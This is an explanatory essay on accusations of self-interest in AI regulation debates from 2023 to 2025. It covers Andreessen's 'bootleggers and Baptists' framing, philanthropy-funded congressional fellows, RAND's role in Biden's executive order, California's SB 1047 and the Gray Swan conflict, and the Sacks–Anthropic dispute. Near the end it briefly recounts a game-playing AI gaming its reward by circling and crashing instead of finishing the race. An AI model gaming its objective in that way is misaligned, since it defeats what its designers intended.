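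He concluded that each side was protecting its own interests. Regulators want to avoid mistakes, difficult enforcement and angry legislators, so they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, even if a more flexible rule would be cheaper for society. Companies and their workers want protection from competition and new technology. A costly rule can protect them if it costs their competitors more.

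Yandle's example was a law that closes bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the law because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like it because it removes their legal competitors for a day. Officials are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) added that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law, and the bootleggers spend part of their expected profits on getting it passed. Yandle also stressed that the details of a law matter to bootleggers, since a ban on Sunday sales helps them but a ban on Sunday drinking would ruin them. In 1977, for instance, Congress required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, including those that burned cleaner coal. Most environmental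 groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because cleaner western coal had lost much of its advantage.

The theory explains why a law passes and what form it takes, but not whether the problem is real. The Baptists can be sincere, and Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* describes their support as moral rather than narrowly self-interested. They can also be right about the problem. In Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl, logging limits on federal land drove up the price of timber, and Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own forests, earned $86.6 million in one quarter of 1992, 81 per cent more than a year before. Those profits are not evidence about whether the owl was in danger, but they are a reason to check whether some other rule could have protected it without enriching Weyerhaeuser.

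Andreessen (2023) published "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, which invests in AI start-ups. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). He called people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity or society "Baptists". His "bootleggers" were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He predicted that the executives would win and that the result would be "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023).

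He added that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets pay them to attack AI. He wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger".

This differs from Yandle's theory, in which the bootlegger makes his money from the law, because a campaigner's salary comes from the campaign. Baptist ministers were paid too, and Yandle did not count them as bootleggers for that. Under Andreessen's definition, hardly any professional advocate could be a Baptist, and the lobbyists he pays to argue against AI regulation would fail an equivalent test. His version also damages a person's reputation more than Yandle's does, because it treats a salary as evidence of bad faith. Andreessen did not rely on this argument alone. He goes on to discuss the risks one by one in the essay, and he calls the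 idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error.

Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher who ran the start-up Landing AI, had already called a government-imposed pause "anti-competitive", as Kahn reported. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that a handful of companies would control AI.

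These critics had interests as well. Meta was giving away its Llama models, and strict licensing could have stopped it. Ng and LeCun may still have been right about who would suffer. Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers, and someone who publishes a model openly cannot control what others do with it.

Hinton replied to Ng that the idea of a big-technology plot did not fit his own case, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. That is a good answer for Hinton and the academics, but not for Altman, who was running an AI company while warning about AI.

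### What the companies lobbied for

The two accusations imply different behaviour by the companies. If the companies warned of extinction to distract politicians, they would likely have resisted binding rules, especially on products already on sale. If they warned to shut out competitors, they would likely have lobbied for expensive rules.

OpenAI's record mostly fits the first prediction. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 article by a self-described member of the AI safety community, reports that the company lobbied to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. Some of that lobbying came before either letter. In September 2022, OpenAI told European officials that its earlier model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2025, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies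 release powerful models, two years after he had proposed licensing such models.

OpenAI put a lot of effort into making regulation lighter, which a company counting on heavy regulation to protect it would hardly have done. Altman may still have wanted licences in 2023 and changed his mind when his competitors or the politics changed, or OpenAI may have welcomed one particular licensing scheme while fighting every other rule. This reasoning about OpenAI does not apply to Anthropic, which endorsed a binding safety law in California in 2025.

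Much of the other lobbying came from companies whose leaders had signed neither letter. Transformer counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta, and IBM said it had about ten. According to Corporate Europe Observatory figures cited in the article, two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Meta sent policymakers 134 pages of suggestions for rewriting the AI Act.

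Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, urged governments in a speech to concentrate on "current problems", such as how to detect AI-generated content, instead of "speculative future risks". If suiting an AI company were enough to discredit a concern, Clegg's speech would discredit the concern about current problems that Gebru and her colleagues had been raising for years.

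## Philanthropy-funded advisers in Washington and London, 2023–2024

Critics of the open letters mostly suspected AI companies. In autumn 2023, reporters at Politico, a news outlet that covers government, instead examined a foundation and the advisers it funded. They found grants, salaries and job placements that anyone could check, but much less evidence of the money's effects.

### The Horizon fellows

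On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Such fellows are specialists who usually stay for a year or two and are paid by an outside funder.

The money reached the advisers through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said Horizon started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until it could set up its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's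 executive director, said Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices and now operated independently. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

Several Horizon fellows worked close to the people writing AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his AI plans, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

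The offices knew they had Horizon fellows, and most defended the arrangement. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided policy and senior aides supervised the fellow. Young's said his fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. The answers Bordelon printed do not show whether the offices knew who was funding Horizon.

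Horizon listed its fellows online, and Open Philanthropy's website said the fellows would help with "drafting legislation". Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story in Fortune four days later, therefore went too far in writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the fairer complaint that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from. He asked how people would react if a pro-Israel lobby funded foreign policy staff through a seemingly separate foundation.

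The arrangement appears to have been lawful. Bordelon cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the pay of people they lend to the government. In the Senate, Rule 41 also requires supervisors to report who is paying any outside-funded person working in their office for more than four weeks. Such a report would name Horizon, so a reader would have to look up its donors separately.

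Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, which is a stricter standard than the law's. Horizon's fellowship fails that standard, because its funder, Open Philanthropy, had views on AI policy and the fellows worked on AI policy. Stretton also said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", but the industry was not paying the fellows.

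Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, stating that interest probably attracts more applicants who already worry about catastrophe.

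### Fellows paid for by technology companies

AI companies were also funding congressional staff. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 3 December 2023) described six new AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided roughly 35 per cent of the programme's money. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the six.

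Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme to the association's head over dinner in July. He then asked friends who ran technology companies to pay for it. The association said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows, and Open Philanthropy described its own role the same way.

Stretton objected to this programme as well, comparing it to big banks paying for staff on the committee that writes banking law. The comparison fits the five companies better than it fits Open Philanthropy, because the companies sold AI products or the chips that run them and would have to obey whatever Congress passed. The two programmes overlapped, since Horizon gave the association $150,000 to help start its AI fellowships.

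*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes a precedent. Politico had reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies at the time.

Congress accepts such help because it has few technical experts of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and an aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that offices remained "woefully underfunded and understaffed". Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Congress still has too little expertise, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes briefings sponsored by AI companies as one of the things that fill the gap.

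### Who stood to gain

The critics Bordelon cited suspected that all this would benefit the leading AI companies, to which Open Philanthropy had close ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic.

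Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic was the clearest financial interest. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant and received no shares, and Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any return from Anthropic into his philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He can no longer profit from those shares, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

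The critics then had to show that the policies would help the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the few firms able to comply. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. That may be true of start-ups that stay small, but one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would eventually need a licence too. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", which makes it less likely that the network was promoting licensing on Anthropic's behalf.

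Bordelon did not claim to have an example of a fellow who had changed a bill for a funder's benefit. In an interview with Schreckinger (2023), *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, he declined to choose between altruism and industry lobbying as the explanation, and said even critics thought most of these people were "true believers".

His stronger argument was that Open Philanthropy gave so much money, with so few conditions, that think tanks found it hard to refuse, and that experts who thought its focus on extinction was mistaken became reluctant to say so on the record. Funding can narrow a debate in this way even if every donor and researcher is sincere. Levine answered that Open Philanthropy also funded many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

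### RAND and the executive order

The RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, was a better test of influence because its staff had helped with a particular document, the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Part of the order required developers to tell the government when they were training a very powerful model and to hand over the results of safety tests.

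RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House and was well known among effective altruists. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at his discretion, and Bordelon reported another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) lists a further $10.5 million, awarded in October. If these are three separate gifts, the year's total was about $26 million.

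In April Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, also emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said this was because the plan was unfinished. That may be true, but about 40 staffers had apparently seen a proposal that the public could not examine.

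In December Bordelon reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of the executive order. He had obtained a recording of an internal meeting at which other RAND employees worried about the institution's work on AI. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, drew on this reporting in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024. Cruz wrote that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, and that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress.

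Hiday had already told Bordelon that RAND's guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order, which doesn't rule out a role for his staff. RAND's part in the drafting is reasonably well documented, and the dispute is about what kind of help it gave. Liberty Nation repeats an AI researcher's complaint to Politico that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, when it should have been helping the administration carry out its own priorities. Yet governments often take ideas from think tanks, and Alstott had given his testimony in an open hearing six weeks before Biden signed the order.

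Cruz went further and said the order benefited AI companies connected to RAND. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is false, since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The order's reporting rule for general-purpose models applied only to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model of the time was thought to have used. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore likely to be among the first companies to face the rule, and smaller developers were exempt. A company seeking protection from competitors would have gained little from the rule, though it might have preferred reporting to something stricter.

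On 14 December 2023, the House Science Committee's leaders from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its planned grants for AI safety research. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they criticised the agency for not announcing a competition and warned that outside AI safety research was often of poor quality. They named no recipient, but people familiar with the plans told Politico that RAND was one, and a footnote in the letter cited a RAND paper as research that had failed peer review. RAND said the committee had misrepresented its work. Neither of the committee's objections concerned anyone's motives or depended on RAND having wealthy donors.

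In 2026 the Washington Examiner obtained records about an earlier appointment, Matheny's hiring of Ben Buchanan while Matheny was in the White House. Buchanan came from the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded largely with Open Philanthropy's money. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged President Trump to keep them. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner noted that his ties did not mean donors had dictated his views.

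### Advisers in London

In Britain the government gave some of the advisers official posts. A policy paper of March 2023 had mentioned existential risk only briefly, as "high impact, low probability". By September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the Bletchley Park summit and a £100 million taskforce. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the summit, had told effective altruists at a conference in June to consider joining the government or going there on secondment.

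Laurie Clarke, Politico's London reporter, found that three of the four organisations the taskforce announced as partners that September had received money from donors connected with effective altruism. They included the Center for AI Safety and the evaluation team that later became METR. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank funded mainly by a body Jaan Tallinn set up, was about to lend its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to the government for one day a week.

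Companies were more directly involved here than in the Horizon case. That summer the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI had written a paper with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on regulating the most advanced models. The resilience centre presented the paper, which discussed licensing, to Sunak's advisers. Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture and wanted stricter rules, told Clarke that effective altruists had become subservient to the AI companies. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, doubted that people in his field could be objective regulators given their deep connections to the companies.

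Whittlestone said she shared the worry about companies dominating the discussion and had been pushing for more independent experts at the summit. Levine said many Open Philanthropy grantees were supporting strong regulation over the industry's objections. The government denied that its policy was narrowly focused. The AI Now Institute later cited Clarke's article to support the distraction charge.

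The advisers probably affected what the British government paid attention to, since that was the purpose of appointing them. But they were not the only reason it changed its mind. Hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction in the meantime. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who calls himself an effective altruist, said his colleagues had been lobbying for years and were probably no better at it than before, but he thought the world had got worse.

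### Senator Cruz and the Foreign Agents Registration Act

On 21 November 2024 Cruz wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that was holding a conference in San Francisco that week with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz believed GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938 out of concern about Nazi propaganda. Anyone who does political work in the United States as the agent of a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, the activities and the payments. The principal may be a foreign government, company or charity. Someone is an agent if they act at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. The Act also covers people whose work a principal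 directs or largely pays for. Political work includes trying to change American policy, which is legal as long as the agent registers. Exemptions include one for purely academic or scientific activity.

In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz argued that GovAI's political work ruled out the academic exemption. He had good evidence of that work, since GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and met policymakers in Washington. He also pointed out that the centre's American branch was a "virtual office" and that most of its directors were foreign citizens.

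Cruz had much less evidence that GovAI was anyone's agent. He mentioned the joint conference and research collaborations with the British institute, but no payment or instruction from it. Cooperating with a government does not by itself make an organisation its agent, and GovAI had also received grants from Open Philanthropy, an American funder. At one point Cruz called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent". That would make GovAI the foreign body, and the duty to register would fall on whoever was acting for it. A lawyer could try to argue that GovAI's own staff were its agents when they lobbied in Washington, but Cruz did not make that argument.

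Most of Cruz's letter was about the content of the policies. He wrote that people who exaggerated AI's dangers wanted control over AI development and over what citizens could say to each other. He cited no private documents or conduct showing such a motive. The Senate Commerce Committee's headline, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), was more cautious than the letter, in which Cruz said outright that GovAI had to register.

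GovAI told Coulter that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*, 2024). It did not answer the legal argument. Cruz had asked the Justice Department to hand over its records on GovAI by 12 December. The department did not immediately tell FedScoop whether it would respond (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*).

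No investigation or registration seems to have followed. Garland left office in January 2025, and in February his successor, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. Holding a conference and commenting on draft regulations would not meet that description.

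## California's SB 1047, 2024

In July 2024, opponents of SB 1047 said that Dan Hendrycks, who was promoting the bill, would personally make money from it. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools. Neither Politico nor Senator Cruz had identified an AI safety advocate who would personally profit from a law he was promoting.

### What the bill required

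Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving the most expensive AI models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's executive order, but only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June, estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

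Before training, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It then had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, which would be $10 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs. Later violations carried higher maximum penalties.

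Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped draft and promote it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Center for AI Safety's political arm), the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Meta, Google, OpenAI, several trade associations, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator opposed the bill. Local News Matters (2024) reported that among AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. The legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

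Some opponents treated the supporters as a single lobby. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things". He did not name anything the supporters stood to gain. His description fit some of them. The committee's list of registered supporters includes Redwood Research and several other AI safety groups, and Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. But the list also includes the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation.

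### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks's company, Gray Swan, launched publicly on 16 July 2024. By the next day he was answering accusations on X of a conflict of interest. Gorrell (2024) set out the case against him in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, which appeared on 19 July in Pirate Wires, an online publication whose founder, Mike Solana, also worked for the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

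The article alleged that the Center for AI Safety's political arm had written the bill "in all but name", that the bill required outside audits of AI models, and that Gray Swan could profit from the resulting market. It added that Hendrycks might gain power over the whole industry if his company's tools became the standard for judging model safety. The alleged arrangement is close to that of a charity that campaigns for compulsory inspections and also sells them. Such a charity would fail Jeffrey Berry's test for a public interest group.

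Gray Swan's first products were Shade, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model designed to resist misuse. Neither was an audit, and Hendrycks said Gray Swan had no plan to offer the bill's audits. He said those audits would resemble the accounting firm PwC's, checking whether a developer had done what it said and not whether its tests were good enough. Pirate Wires replied that an auditor would need data from a tool like Shade, so developers might buy Gray Swan's products even if they hired someone else for the audit.

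Hendrycks was mostly right about the audits. The final text would have required the auditor to assess in detail the steps the developer took to comply with the law. But one of those steps was a testing procedure that met a "reasonable care" standard, so an auditor might have had to judge the tests as well. Developers would also have had to test their models whether or not an auditor looked at the results. Shade was a testing tool, so the bill could have brought Gray Swan some business.

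It is hard to say how much. Only a handful of companies could afford to train a covered model, and the committee's staff noted that they already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. But those companies were very rich, and a legal duty is a stronger reason to buy a product than a voluntary promise. Legislators knew that such rules create markets. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a later AI bill with compulsory audits, it delayed the audits until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow to meet the demand.

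The timing of the bill's changes counts against the theory that Hendrycks planned it around his company. Until June 2024 the bill offered auditors only an optional accreditation scheme. The committee's amendments then made audits compulsory from 2028, and later amendments brought the date forward to 2026. The sponsors may have encouraged the requirement, but the committee's analysis presents it as the committee's own change. It was also Wiener who first contacted the Center for AI Safety about legislation, according to a correction Pirate Wires added to its article. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said the group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

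Hendrycks is more open to criticism over disclosure. He testified for the bill before a legislative committee on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan's public launch. The legislators had no easy way to learn about his stake unless he told them. He also called himself an adviser to Gray Swan in his replies on X, while its website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, put the value of the equity at about $20 million, though any valuation of such a young private company is partly a guess. According to TIME, Hendrycks had made a similar arrangement with Elon Musk's company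 xAI, which he advised for $1 a year and no equity.

Hendrycks had a conflict of interest until late July, and his critics were right to raise it, but they did not show that it had changed the bill or his opinion of it. He had been warning about AI before Gray Swan existed, and he kept supporting the bill after agreeing to give up his shares in the company. That is what one would expect of someone who believed in the bill, although giving up the shares also spared it further embarrassment.

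### Would the bill have protected large companies?

Most of the leading AI companies did not support the bill, which is evidence against the idea that it was meant to shield them from competition. Google told legislators it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta said it would deter innovation. Lovely (2024) reports in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that OpenAI told Wiener the federal government should handle serious AI risks, and that Microsoft was officially neutral but also preferred a national law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

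Anthropic's position was more favourable. It offered to support the bill if Wiener made extensive changes, above all by dropping the state's power to sue developers before any harm occurred. Wiener reluctantly agreed to most of this in August. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the changes significantly weakened the bill's protection against catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he was not certain. Musk, whose xAI was also likely to train covered models, endorsed the bill a few days later.

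Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which is good evidence that they expected to be worse off under it. Those who saw the bill as a case of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which moral advocates and companies that stand to profit support the same regulation, had to explain why most of the companies opposed it. Anthropic fits the theory better than the others, but the change it won made the bill less burdensome for every covered developer, including its competitors.

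The thresholds also exempted nearly all start-ups. A state agency could adjust the computing threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million minimum. a16z claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. Brookings called this a misreading, but the committee's June draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. It did set a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The final version added the $10 million minimum.

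Compliance costs can still favour incumbents, because a start-up may later want to train a covered model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers and leave fewer new ones. But even if lawyers, testing and audits cost $5 million a year, they would be a much smaller barrier to entry than the $100 million spent on computing. Liability might have worried investors more. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, told a Fortune (2024) conference after the veto that developer liability made this the worst of the AI bills.

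A better argument concerned companies far below the threshold. Many start-ups build on models that Meta and others publish for anyone to download. Brookings noted that a determined user could strip the safeguards from such a model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a jury might find it careless to publish a dangerous model, Meta might stop publishing its best ones, and the start-ups would have to pay a company such as OpenAI or Google instead. Yann LeCun predicted that Meta would be fine but that AI start-ups would "just die". He exaggerated, and existing negligence law may already have posed some of the same risk. But the bill could have helped sellers of closed models this way, even though they had not asked for it.

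### The venture capital firms' campaign

a16z and Y Combinator said they were defending small companies, which a16z called "little tech". They had large ones to defend as well. Both owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

Some of their allies had undeclared or awkward interests too. Lovely reports that Li attacked the bill in a Fortune article that did not mention a16z's recent investment in her start-up. Her case resembles Hendrycks's, since readers would have taken her for an independent expert. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman who wrote a letter against the bill, had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

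The bill's supporters often accused its opponents of being special interests. Gandhi wrote *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* (2024) as an officer of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. The headline's "Big Tech" label does not fit the letter against the bill that Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders had signed. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused a16z's side of putting personal profits ahead of the truth, but he considered two of the bill's critics, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, honest.

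The best-known false claim was that founders could go to prison. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that venture capital firms spread it. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim grew out of a real provision in earlier versions of the bill, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries a prison sentence of up to four years in California, as Chamber of Progress noted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

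Brookings explained that perjury means knowingly stating something false. A developer who lied about its safety protocol could have faced prosecution, but one who made an honest mistake or failed to foresee a crime could not properly have been convicted. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury, because intent is hard to prove. Brookings acknowledged a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. A founder whose models fell below the bill's thresholds would have had nothing to certify.

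Brookings was less critical of Li's claim that requiring developers to be able to shut down a model would destroy open-source AI. The bill's wording was ambiguous when she made the claim, and Wiener later clarified that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control.

The campaign affected the text of the bill. Wiener removed the perjury penalty and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Critics had wrongly claimed that "reasonable assurance" meant guaranteeing that a model could never cause harm, and Brookings thought this misreading had probably contributed to the change.

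### The veto

No comparable evidence links the attacks on the sponsors' motives to the bill's defeat. The legislature passed the bill nearly six weeks after the Pirate Wires article. Even a16z did not attack motives in its formal letter to Wiener of 2 August, which said the firm was confident that he meant to protect Californians (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) likewise called the bill "well-intentioned" and did not mention the sponsors, their donors or Gray Swan. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was being used for something risky. Critics who feared regulatory capture had made a different complaint, that the bill would hurt small developers.

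The economic objections and the companies' opposition would be enough to explain the veto without the charge against Hendrycks. Newsom noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, writes that he acted amid strong opposition from many in Silicon Valley. Someone may still have repeated the charge to him in private, as a veto message need not list everything that influenced a governor.

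In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower AI safety law also written by Wiener. Encode and Economic Security California Action had sponsored both bills, so their involvement evidently had not deterred him. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor and the law did not require audits, so his signing it does not show whether the Gray Swan dispute had counted against SB 1047.

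## The White House and OpenAI against safety groups, autumn 2025

Most of the people who attacked SB 1047's sponsors were investors and writers, who could damage reputations but had no official power. In October 2025 the accusations came from David Sacks, a White House adviser, and OpenAI, which was in the middle of a lawsuit. Within days of each other, Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening the public for commercial gain, and OpenAI defended its legal demands for small nonprofits' donor lists and correspondence. Zeff treated the two as one story because both suggested that safety advocates were serving either themselves or a hidden billionaire.

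### Jack Clark's essay and David Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley in early October 2025 and published it in his newsletter on the 13th as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compares the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark thinks people who look closely at AI will instead find "true creatures", which their makers grow rather than design and do not fully understand.

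He gives two main reasons for being afraid. One is that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling for points, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this scored better than finishing the race. The other is that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

Clark's proposals were modest. He wanted companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs and mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. A suspicious reader could still quote his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He also claimed that "some people" were spending tremendous amounts to convince the public that AI is just a tool. He named nobody and gave no figures, so this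 was much the same insinuation that Sacks was about to make about him.

Sacks replied on X on 14 October, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, is the obvious law on which to test Sacks's theory. Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse it. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic had published such a plan since 2023, so a law requiring everyone to write one would add little work for Anthropic, which is probably the best evidence for Sacks's theory. But OpenAI and Google had also published theirs, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual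 revenue, so very few start-ups would ever have to write the plan.

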